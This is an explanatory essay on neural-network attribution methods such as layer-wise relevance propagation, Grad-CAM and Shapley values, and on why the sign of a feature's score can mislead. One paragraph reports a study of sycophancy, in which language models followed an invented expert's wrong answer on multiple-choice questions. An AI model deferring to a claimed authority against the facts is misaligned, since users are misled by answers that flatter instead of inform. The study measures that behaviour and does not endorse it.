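Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that works backwards from the output. The output neuron has a relevance equal to its score. This relevance is divided among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the process repeats layer by layer until it reaches the input. Each layer's relevance adds up to the output score. According to *What is relevant in a text document?*, an input's relevance indicates whether it counted for a decision, against it or hardly at all. Heatmaps of medical images often show this in colour, as in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, where red pixels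 support a class and blue ones contradict it.

Let z_ij be what neuron i contributes to neuron j in the next layer, that is, its activity times the weight between them. The basic rule, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives it, is:

R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (z_j + ε sign(z_j)) ] × R_j

where z_j is the total input to neuron j and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A common alternative separates positive from negative contributions and gives them different weights, α and β:

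R_i = Σ_j [ α z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻ ] × R_j

Here z⁺ is a contribution if it is positive, and z⁻ is the size of a contribution if it is negative. Each is zero otherwise. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes, the scores still sum to the output if α − β = 1.

For the patient in the chest example, the relevance to distribute is the logit of 0.5. Leaving aside the constant −1 in the network's formula, the results are:

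| Weights | Opacity | Fever | Normal oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| α = 3, β = 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

Every row adds up to 0.5. With β = 0, the evidence against pneumonia disappears and the remaining scores shrink to keep the same total. Readers therefore can't tell from the first row that anything is missing, whereas omitting a negative Shapley value leaves a sum that is visibly too large.

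In the other two rows, the problem is instead that the user's choice of β determines the size of the negative score. Suppose the network's weight for normal oxygen were −0.1 instead of −1.5. The logit would be 1.9, and with α = 2 and β = 1 normal oxygen would score −1.9, almost four times as much as before. Because it is the only feature that counts against pneumonia, it receives the whole negative share however weak it is. A deep network spreads that share over many neurons, but the formula still fixes the ratio of negative to positive relevance at each neuron that receives both. These scores can show which inputs opposed an output, but they are a poor guide to how strongly they opposed it.

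Researchers also use a rule that has a single setting, γ, and multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. Normal oxygen scores −0.50 with γ = 0 and −0.17 with γ = 1, and its score approaches zero as γ grows.

### Reasons for discarding the sign

The simplest gradient method scores each input x_i by the derivative ∂f/∂x_i. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) keeps the sign in applying this method to a network that finds blood vessels in three-dimensional scans. A positive value counts towards "vessel" and a negative one towards "background". Other researchers take the absolute value. In the chest network, the absolute gradients of the logit are 2 for opacity, 1 for fever and 1.5 for normal oxygen. Normal oxygen therefore ranks second, but the scores don't show that it counted against pneumonia.

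Dropping the sign is easier to defend for a plain gradient than for a Shapley value. The gradient's sign shows whether the output would rise or fall if the input's value increased, not whether the feature counted against the output. For example, the gradient for "normal oxygen" is still −1.5 for a patient with low oxygen, who does not have that feature. Someone who only wants to know which pixels an image classifier is sensitive to may have little use for the sign.

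Some researchers use both signed and unsigned scores. *XU-RS* (2026) explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty. The model represents each word in the prompt as a long list of numbers, and the method assigns each number a signed contribution. To rank the words, the method squares each word's contributions, adds them and takes the square root, so the result is never negative. To check that the scores account for the output, it adds the signed contributions instead.

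The usual reason for favouring positive contributions in relevance propagation is to emphasise them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes one such rule as an attempt to bring out the positive influences on a prediction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maps the parts of an image that matter for detecting a concept, and removes negative values to make the maps visually clearer.

The best-known method that discards negative values is Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps for image classifiers. A late layer of such a network contains many channels, each of which is a coarse map A^k of where the network detects some pattern. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each channel by averaging the gradient of the class score y over the map's Z positions:

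w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets every negative value to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A^k), where ReLU(u) = max(u, 0)

In Grad-CAM, channels with negative weights still count, since they can cancel positive evidence at the same position. But the method then sets negative totals to zero, so a position where the evidence against the class is stronger looks the same as one with no effect. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) restates the reason for this step, which is that only features with a positive influence on the class are of interest.

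The original paper, *Grad-CAM* (2016), also tested removing the step, which raised the error in locating objects by 15.3%. The paper attributes the negative values to confusion between several classes in the same picture. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a variant, goes further and ignores negative gradients when it computes the weights. A version that used all the gradients did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs.

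These results are good reasons to remove negative values when the task is to find an object, but weaker reasons to remove them from an explanation. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the dog lowers the score for "cat". A map that marks the dog as negative is less useful for locating the cat, but someone who wants to know why the score for "cat" was low needs to see that the dog lowered it. The localisation test compares the heatmap with the object's position, so it cannot show whether the network used the regions that the ReLU removes.

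### Opposite effects of a single feature

Signed scores can still lose some of the evidence against an output. The same feature may raise the output along one path through the network and lower it along another. If the two effects are equal in size, they cancel, and the feature scores zero, the same as a feature that the network ignores.

Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (*CAFE*, 2023) give a medical example of how conflicting inputs can disappear from an explanation. A network predicts a patient's risk of death, and a normal temperature usually lowers the prediction. If the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever, the network may discount the temperature. They argue that an explanation should show this conflict and not present the temperature and the drug as having no effect.

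They demonstrate the problem with a network that outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ, a function known as XNOR. It has two hidden neurons:

- hidden 1 = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- hidden 2 = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- output = 1 − hidden 1 − hidden 2

Both hidden neurons are at zero and the output is 1 for both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). If a method's scores add up to the change in output, they must therefore add up to zero, and since the inputs play symmetrical roles, each gets zero. Shapley values average each input's effect over both orders in which the inputs can change from 0 to 1. The first change lowers the output from 1 to 0 and the second raises it back to 1, so each input's average is zero. Occlusion measures only the second change and gives both inputs +1.

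CAFE gives each feature a positive and a negative score and carries the two through the network separately. In the example, x₁ raises hidden 1, which would lower the output by 1. It also keeps x₂ from switching on hidden 2, which prevents the output from falling by 1. CAFE gives both x₁ and x₂ the scores +1 and −1. It also gives +1 to the output formula's constant, which produces the output of 1. Users choose how much the cancelled effects count, from 0 to 1. The scores above use a setting of 1, and at 0 both inputs score zero.

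Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE on artificial data in which some features switched off the effects of others, so that they could specify the correct scores. In the setting with the most frequent conflicts, CAFE's typical error was 0.35, compared with 1.59 for the best alternative, a sampling version of Shapley values, and 3.18 for integrated gradients. On networks trained on real data, CAFE's advantage was much smaller and sometimes disappeared. For a network that predicts deaths in hospital, CAFE's best error was 2.08 and the Shapley method's was 2.19. In both experiments, they merged CAFE's two scores into one to make the comparison fair, so they did not test whether people learn more from seeing both, which they leave to future user studies.

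In the same paper, Dejl and colleagues warn that when integrated gradients balances a large negative score with a large positive one, the scores may come from the method's approximations and not from any real conflict. In another small network, the method gives two features scores of −5.66 and +5.77, although the output changes by only about 0.11. They calculate that the second feature could have raised the output by 0.16 at most.

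Another approach breaks a feature's score into the parts that cancel. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) splits each pixel's relevance among several concepts the network uses. For the class "basketball", these were the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball. Under certain assumptions, a pixel's scores for all the concepts add up to its ordinary score, so one can find a pixel that supports the class through one concept and opposes it through another.

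*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) finds such a conflict between parts of a language model told not to use a particular word. In the last layers, the attention mechanism, which carries information between words, lowered the forbidden word's logit. The feed-forward parts of the same layers, which process each position separately, raised it. These contributions add up to the word's final logit, but the total alone would not show that they had opposite signs.

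*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea. Its basic unit is a walk, a path through the network that includes one neuron from each layer. Each walk is assigned a relevance so that the relevances of all walks sum to 1, and the relevance of any set of walks is the sum of its members' relevances. Relevance follows the rules of probability, except that it can be negative. A feature's relevance is the sum over all walks that start from it. Walks with opposite signs cancel in this sum, but one can still examine them individually.

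In the chest network, each feature has only one walk. If we again leave out the constant, opacity has a relevance of 1.33, fever 0.67 and normal oxygen −1, which sum to 1. We cannot read relevance as a share of the output, because opacity and fever together would make up 200% of it.

Xiong and colleagues require the contributions to each neuron to have a positive sum, because they divide by it. A patient with a fever, normal oxygen and a clear X-ray doesn't meet this condition, since the contributions sum to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Dividing by this sum anyway would give fever a relevance of −2 and normal oxygen +3, with signs opposite to their effects on the logit.

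On a small network that reads handwritten digits, Xiong and colleagues used a rule that keeps negative contributions. The relevance of pairs of hidden neurons correlated at 0.95 with the effect of removing both neurons, while the sum of the neurons' separate relevances correlated at only 0.46. For a larger network that classifies photographs, they used a rule without negative contributions in the convolutional layers, which do most of the image processing. The evidence for their treatment of negative relevance therefore comes mainly from the small network.

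### Signed and unsigned scores in recent tests

Most tests of attribution scores remove features and measure how the output changes. Sarpong and Commey describe a common version that removes features from the largest score to the smallest, ignoring sign. For the chest patient, the order is opacity, normal oxygen, then fever, and the probability goes from 0.62 to 0.18, up to 0.50, then down to 0.27. Ordering by signed score puts normal oxygen last, and the probability goes from 0.62 to 0.18, then 0.08, then 0.27. A test that scores a faster drop higher will rate the signed ranking better, even though both rankings use the same attribution scores.

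*Seeing Why* (2026) reports that deleting pixels chosen by their evidence for the correct class had a large effect on the accuracy of two unusual image classifiers, one made of optical plates and the other a quantum circuit. Deleting the 5% of pixels with the most evidence for that class reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 8.7% for the plates and from 56.3% to 4.7% for the circuit. Deleting the most negative pixels raised it to 97.3% and 94.0%. Choosing these pixels requires knowing the correct class, so this is not a way to build a better classifier. The paper also ranked pixels by their evidence for the answer the classifier gave. Deleting the most negative ones never changed that answer and increased its lead over the alternatives.

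The negative scores did identify pixels that lowered the output. The paper notes that the test is close to the definition of the scores, because deleting a pixel sets it to its baseline value. It also notes that images with deleted pixels no longer resemble the training data.

Ignoring the sign of the scores can be better for finding everything the network uses. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by signed score and by absolute score. With the absolute ranking, the top 5% of pixels were enough for over 98% accuracy on every digit, though the signed ranking did better at smaller percentages. The pixels with negative scores tended to lie close to the digit, which makes sense because a blank space beside a stroke can distinguish one digit from another.

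*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares two versions of one method on several image networks. Like integrated gradients, the method follows a path from the baseline to the image. At each step, the standard version gives every pixel the sign of the output's change, while the signed version gives each pixel the sign of its own gradient. The standard version was more faithful to the network in every comparison, by a factor of up to 2.1 on a deletion test. The signed version matched the object's position better on two of three measures, because the contributions of pixels whose influence kept changing direction cancelled out. For Grad-CAM, by contrast, removing negative values improved localisation. The two findings are compatible because Grad-CAM also lets opposing evidence cancel before it removes any remaining negative values.

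In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) make the clearest case for using only positive scores with language models. They gave five models multiple-choice questions in which an invented expert endorsed a wrong answer. Using integrated gradients, they measured what share of the positive scores fell on the text about the expert and what share fell on the question. In 57 of 75 configurations, the expert's share differed significantly between answers that followed the expert and answers that resisted. When they included negative scores, that number fell to 31. About half of all the words and word fragments had negative scores, and the largest negative scores were mostly on punctuation and words like "the".

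Part of this result comes from how Nguyen and colleagues built their measure, a ratio that becomes unstable when positive and negative scores nearly cancel because its denominator approaches zero. Calculating separate shares for positive and negative scores would avoid that. The choice of output may matter too, because they explain the logit of the model's chosen answer. If the model chooses B despite the expert's support for A, that support may raise A's logit without changing B's. It then makes B less probable but receives no negative score.

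Liang and colleagues, who explain log-probabilities, do not have this problem. On one model, ranking words by their signed scores gave the best results on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test. For a second test, which compares the drop in the output with the share of support removed, they set negative scores to zero and got the best results on 11 of the 13. They compared their method only with different methods, not with an unsigned version of their own, so these results do not show how much the sign contributed.

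A score can also get the sign of a feature's effect right but its size wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used a method based on Shapley values to score features inside a language model, then intervened on those features to measure their real effects. Most of the agreement between scores and effects disappeared after correcting for the number of comparisons. Scores computed for each case predicted both the direction and the size of effects better than general scores did, but only the advantage in predicting direction remained after controlling for how active each feature was.

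## Why the sign of a feature's score can change

Two correct calculations can give one feature scores of opposite sign. They may compare the input with different alternatives, combine the feature with different values of the other features, or measure its effect on different outputs. A description of a factor as negatively relevant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all three.

### The comparison

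Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, discusses a drug trial that he takes from Humphreys. Researchers randomly assign ten patients each to a placebo, a moderate dose and a strong dose. The probability of recovery is 0.2 on the placebo, 0.4 on the moderate dose and 0.9 on the strong dose.

Compared with the placebo, the moderate dose raises the probability of recovery by 0.2. Compared with the other patients in the trial, half of whom got the placebo and half the strong dose, it lowers the probability by 0.15, from 0.55 to 0.4. A doctor whose patient cannot afford the strong dose would be foolish to withhold the moderate one because of the second comparison. The result of that comparison also depends on how many patients got each treatment. If placebos outnumbered strong doses by more than five to two, the change would be positive, even though the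 drug would act on the body in the same way.

Humphreys's solution is to compare each cause with a neutral state, which for the drug is the placebo. Hitchcock objects that some causes have no suitable neutral state. If the neutral blood pressure is zero, a dangerously high blood pressure of 180/120 promotes survival, since nobody survives at zero. If the neutral value is a healthy 120/80, healthy blood pressure makes no difference to survival. If the neutral value is the population's average, the effect of a given blood pressure depends on who else is in the population.

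Hitchcock prefers to name the alternative in each comparison, an idea he adapts from the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin. He takes the drug's full relevance to recovery to be the whole function from dose to probability, and "the moderate dose promotes recovery" compares only two points on that function. Some comparisons give very little information. Suppose the probability of surviving without serious medical problems is 0.2 on the placebo, 0.3 on the moderate dose and 0.1 on the strong one. Whether taking the drug at all raises that probability depends on how many people take each dose. If equal numbers take the moderate and strong doses, the average is 0.2, the same as on the placebo.

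A baseline can likewise be a single input, like the placebo, or a distribution of inputs, like a mixture of treatments. SHAP, the most widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, usually averages over training data. If it averaged over the whole trial, the average probability of recovery would be 0.5, so the moderate dose would score −0.1. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that average over many baselines to depend less on any one of them. This can make scores more stable, but they still depend on how much weight each baseline gets.

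Another option is to compare an input with one other real case. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares pairs of houses in this way to explain house prices. Its scores for floor area, building quality and traffic noise had the expected sign more often than those of the other methods tested. A buyer may well find this comparison easier to understand. But the expected signs come from beliefs about houses, so if a model had wrongly learned to predict higher prices for houses with more traffic noise, correct scores for that model would fail this test.

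Sometimes there is a good reason to reject one of the comparisons. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". To measure what one component contributes, they ran the model on the sentence, then on a corrupted version, and then on the corrupted version again with that component's original activity restored.

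One component helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence by adding random noise to the second "John", restoring this component's activity lowered the probability of "Mary". When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" instead, the negative effect disappeared. They suspect that the noise disrupted the component by putting the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. If so, the negative score was an artefact of the noise. They recommend replacing names rather than adding noise.

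### The other features

Salmon adapts an example from Humphreys in which a car leaves the road at a bend. There was sand on the road, which makes a dry surface slippery, so the sand seems to have contributed to the accident. Then we learn that the road was icy. Sand gives tyres a better grip on ice, so it was a counteracting cause after all. Salmon calls the ice a defeating condition, because learning about it forces us to withdraw the earlier explanation. Some invented probabilities make the reversal explicit:

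| Road | Probability of leaving it |
|---|---|
| Dry, no sand | 0.05 |
| Dry, sand | 0.20 |
| Icy, no sand | 0.60 |
| Icy, sand | 0.40 |

Suppose we explain the risk on the icy, sandy road with a dry, sand-free road as the baseline. Adding the sand first raises the probability by 0.15, but adding it after the ice lowers the probability by 0.20. The sand's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.025, while the ice's is 0.375. The sand therefore seems hardly to matter, although it has a large effect in either order.

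If the probability of an accident with both ice and sand were 0.50 instead of 0.40, the sand's Shapley value would be +0.025, even though sand would still lower the probability on an icy road by 0.10. Occlusion, which removes only the sand, would give −0.10, and so would a Shapley value computed from an icy, sand-free baseline. Comparing with an icy, sand-free road is better for judging whether the sand made this accident less likely, because the car was on an icy road. The first Shapley value gives equal weight to sand's effect on a dry road.

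The scores of −0.025 and 0.375 also fit a model in which sand lowers the probability by 0.025 on every road and ice raises it by 0.375, so they don't show that the sand's effect reverses. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves more generally that functions with different interactions between features can have indistinguishable SHAP scores.

Philosophers have disagreed about what to call a factor like sand. Ellery Eells held that a positive cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context and a negative cause must lower it in every context, a requirement known as context-unanimity. Sand does neither, so Eells would call it mixed. Brian Skyrms proposed that a positive cause need only raise the probability in some context and lower it in none, but sand fails that test too. According to Hitchcock, Eells defended his stricter rule partly because it conveys more precise information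 about the probabilities. This is a good reason to use "mixed" in reports on a model's general behaviour, since a reader told only that sand is "negative" would expect it to help on dry roads.

Averaging a feature's scores over many inputs hides changes in their sign. *φ-Table* (2025) makes this point about SHAP, noting that interactions, thresholds and correlated features can make a feature important without giving it a stable direction. It therefore reports importance and direction separately, and marks a direction as ambiguous when the data do not determine it.

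*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* shows how much averaging scores can matter. The scores measured how much internal features of GPT-2 Small contributed to a small classifier of film reviews, and the effects were changes in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Among features active in a given sentence, scores for that sentence had a rank correlation of 0.14 with the signed effects. The average scores had a correlation of −0.31, so features with higher average scores tended to have lower signed effects.

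These figures are for a linear classifier, in which each feature has a fixed weight. In a separate test, the weights predicted the direction of the effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41, but the average SHAP scores did not. This is probably because a feature's SHAP score in a linear model is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value. Over many similar sentences, those differences average about zero, so the sign of the average score is largely due to chance.

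### The output

Suppose a network gives classes A and B logits of 1 and 0. Adding a feature raises A's logit by 1 and B's by 3. The logits are now 2 and 3, so the probability of A falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The feature counts in favour of A on the logit scale and against it on the probability scale. This cannot happen in the chest network, because the logit for "no pneumonia" is always zero.

*ECSEL* (2026) derives the general rule for small changes. If G_r is the rate at which a feature raises the logit of class r, and p_r is that class's probability, then:

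rate of change of p_c = p_c × (G_c − Σ_r p_r G_r)

A feature raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average increase over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the average increase is initially 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3 = 1.54, which is more than the increase of 1 for A.

Cai and colleagues give the version for larger changes. They raise *e* to the power of the feature's effect on each logit, then compare the result for A with the average result for the other classes, weighted by how probable each class is if A is wrong. If A's result is above 1 but below that average, the feature raises A's logit but lowers its probability, and they call the feature a "weak positive contributor".

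The sign can therefore depend on classes left out of the explanation. Suppose B's logit starts at −3 instead of 0, and there is a third class, C, with a logit of 0 that the feature does not affect. The feature still adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to B's, but the probability of A now rises from 0.72 to 0.79. B's logit increases more than A's, but it starts so low that the increase takes little probability from A.

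A feature with a negative score can still help a network recognise the class. Cai and colleagues examined a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels from a set of images and retrains the network on what remains. Retrained networks often stay surprisingly accurate, and they argue that this is partly because the test leaves the pixels with negative scores in place. Some of these pixels are better evidence for another class but still carry information about the correct one, which the retrained network learns to use. When the researchers instead removed the 90% of pixels with the largest scores in absolute value, accuracy was 6% lower than after removing pixels at random.

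One remedy, used in *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), is to score a feature by its effect on the difference between the logits of a chosen class and a named rival. In the two-class example, the feature changes A's lead over B from 1 to −1, so it scores −2, and the negative sign agrees with the fall in A's probability. With more classes, the sign depends on the rival. If the feature does not affect class C's logit, it scores +1 for A against C. This method is close to van Fraassen's view that an explanation answers a question with a contrast class, except that each score covers only one rival.

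Researchers who study the internal components of language models have run into the same problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that measuring a single logit can make a component look important to one answer when the component raises the logits of many answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) notes that a component may also support the correct answer only by lowering the logits of its rivals. Suppose a component leaves A's logit at 1 and lowers B's from 0 to −2. The probability of A rises from 0.73 to 0.95, but the component's score on A's logit is zero.

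Measuring probabilities can miss a component that works against the correct answer, because a probability already close to zero has little room to fall. GPT-2 Small contains two components that work against the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Using name replacement, Zhang and Nanda found both when they measured the difference between the two names' logits, but only one when they measured the probability of the correct name. They recommend the logit difference partly for this reason.

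### Correlated features

Even after making all three choices, one must decide how to treat features that tend to occur together. In Hitchcock's example, smoking could raise the probability of lung cancer both among people exposed to asbestos and among people who are not, yet smokers might still get less lung cancer overall if few of them were exposed to asbestos. Eells would therefore hold asbestos exposure fixed when assessing smoking, but not the pollutants that smoking leaves in the lungs, since they are part of how it causes cancer.

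For Shapley values, the choice is in how to compute an output when only some features are present. Let S be the set of those features, x the actual input and X a random input from the data. The two usual definitions are:

- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version takes values for the missing features from random cases in the data, while the conditional version uses only cases that share the values of the features in S. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

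*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a small example. A model has two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it outputs the first one. The inputs agree 90% of the time, and both are 1 in the case being explained. The second input's interventional score is zero because the model ignores it, but its conditional score is +0.2. Learning that the second input is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9 when the first input is unknown, and doesn't change it when the first is known. The conditional score is the average of these two changes.

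A small change to the model produces scores of opposite sign. Let the output be the first input minus 0.2 times the second:

| Shapley values | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Conditional | 0.26 | +0.14 | 0.40 |

The second input can only lower the model's output. Its conditional score is positive because it usually appears with the first input, which raises the output a lot.

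*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the resulting debate over whether a feature the model does not use should get any credit. One argument for giving it credit is that doing so can expose proxies. In redlining, for instance, lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, and neighbourhood served as a proxy for race. A conditional score could show that race was informative about a model's decisions even if the model did not use race.

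A different problem with the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on unusual inputs. In the small example, the two inputs disagree in only 10% of real cases, but fixing the first and drawing the second at random makes them disagree half the time. When features are strongly correlated, some of these artificial inputs lie where the model had little or no training data, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows for a pair of features. The scores then depend partly on predictions that training did little or nothing to make accurate.

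Chen and colleagues tested both interventional and conditional values. Interventional values were the better guide for loan applicants who wanted to change a model's decision. In biological data, conditional values found more of the genes that really mattered when the model used only a few of the correlated genes. Interventional values did better when the model itself spread its weight over correlated genes, so changing the model can partly substitute for changing the score. Interventional values seem right for deciding whether a feature counted against a particular output, because conditional values can give a positive score to a feature that the model uses only to lower the output.

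### Predicting the effect of small changes

Increasing a feature that has a positive score can lower the output, though people often read the score as a sign that the output would rise further. In the drug trial, the moderate dose scores +0.1 against the placebo for survival without serious medical problems, but a doctor who increased the dose because of this score would lower the patient's probability of that outcome from 0.3 to 0.1.

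*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, shows how general the problem is. It concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear, in the paper's sense, means that when a model just adds up a function of each feature, each feature's score is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

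The main theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the small interval one is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest inside that interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the interval and any score, some model has both. To prove this, one keeps the model fixed inside the interval and adjusts it elsewhere until it has the chosen score. A model that increases with the feature and one that decreases with it can therefore have the same score, so no rule based only on the scores can reliably beat random guessing at telling such models apart. For example, if a rule correctly identifies at least 80% of increasing models of every kind, there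 are decreasing models that it misclassifies at least 80% of the time.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages over a simple family of models. One is f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1. Suppose the baseline has an average of zero and an average square of m, between 0.5 and 1. The score is then a(1 − m) − 1. For any a between 0.5 and 2, the slope is positive and the score is negative, so the sign is wrong at least about 29% of the time. Their general result is that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. But the baseline matters more than their statement of the result suggests. A baseline fixed at 0.8 also meets their stated condition on m, yet it gives the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

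Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used each feature's score to predict whether increasing that feature slightly would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

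The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most methods recover the effect of each feature correctly. It also does not show that scores are wrong about the comparison they make. If a model has only one feature, a complete score is exactly the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. The mistake is using that difference to predict a different change. Running the model on changed inputs avoids this mistake, but a thorough check may take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which the pixels matter, with no false alarms.

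Some later work overstates the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) say in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) traces the difficulty to the usual axioms and shows that methods satisfying them tend to produce similar scores. If so, switching between these methods is unlikely to help much.

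Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) respond directly to the theorem in *Matryoshka attribution*, avoiding it by learning scores for a specific task. Their method ranks the internal components of a language model. At each training step, it picks a number at random and largely preserves that many of the top-ranked components. It replaces most of the activity of the others with activity from a different input, then adjusts the scores to keep the original answer. The method has the top score on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

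Arora and colleagues point out that their method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had asked methods to do. They also note that adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. That takes the method outside the theorem, but it also means that a score below zero has no special meaning. Components that work against the answer should rank near the bottom, but one cannot tell from the scores alone where they begin.

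*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) defends reading a zero score as a sign that a feature is irrelevant, but first shows how that reading can fail. It constructs a function that clearly depends on one feature of ring-shaped data, although that feature's interventional SHAP score is zero at every point of the ring. The score is zero because the function's values off the ring, where there are no data, cancel the feature's effect.

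One can provably discard a feature safely if its score is zero for every combination of values that the features take separately. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data independently before computing the scores. This result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns what one can learn from scores at a single input.

Retraining can also change the scores. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no method can rank every feature by importance while being both faithful to each model and stable across retrained models. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over 25 or more models gives stable results but leaves interchangeable features tied.

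The sign of a feature's score can differ between models that make identical predictions on the data. Suppose two inputs always agree in the data, and each is 1 half the time. Three models output the first input, the second input, and twice the first minus the second, so their predictions are the same in every real case. When both inputs are 1, the second input's interventional score is 0 in the first model, +0.5 in the second and −0.5 in the third. Its conditional score is +0.25 in all three. That score is stable, but it doesn't show that the second input lowers the output only in the third model.

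## Noise-cancelling inputs and absent features

An input can lower a model's output without being evidence against the thing the model predicts. Suppose a model has to recover a quantity y from two inputs:

- x₁ = y + d
- x₂ = d

Here d is noise that is independent of y. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals y. The weights of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1, equal in magnitude, although x₂ alone carries no information about y. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

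Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers that a classifier's weights can be misleading as a map of the brain signal. In their example, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, a second picks up only the heartbeat, and the classifier subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor gets a negative weight even though it picks up no brain signal, so a surgeon who relied on the weights to locate the signal might cut in the wrong place.

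A suppressor can have a positive weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best classifier gives the second channel a positive weight twice as large as the first channel's. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

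*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. An explanation could then list an old patient's age as counting against the disease, even though old people are as likely to have it as young people.

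### Whether a suppressor is evidence against the output

If x₁ stays fixed and x₂ increases, the output falls, so x₂ is relevant to the model's output. But the target y has the same probability distribution for every value of x₂, so x₂ is statistically irrelevant to y until x₁ is known.

Suppose y and d are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If x₁ is 1, then exactly one of y and d is 1, and the probability that y is 1 is 0.5. This probability falls to 0 if x₂ is also 1 and rises to 1 if x₂ is 0. Salmon defines relevance within a reference class. By his definition, x₂ is irrelevant to y among all cases but relevant among cases in which x₁ is 1. His model would include x₂ in a full explanation of y, since the cases with x₁ = 1 must be divided by x₂ to form homogeneous cells.

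Even when x₁ is known, the sign of x₂'s score does not reliably show whether x₂ was evidence against a high value of y. Suppose y and d are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. The best guess of y from x₁ alone is then x₁/2. In all three cases below, y is 1 and the model correctly outputs 1. The scores use an all-zero baseline.

| x₁ | x₂ | Score of x₂ | Best guess of y from x₁ alone | Output |
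|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | +2 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, learning x₂ lowers the best guess from 1.5 to 1, which agrees with the negative score. In the second row, learning x₂ raises the best guess from 0.75 to 1, but the score is still negative because it compares the actual noise of 0.5 with no noise. Someone who knew x₁ would have expected noise of 0.75.

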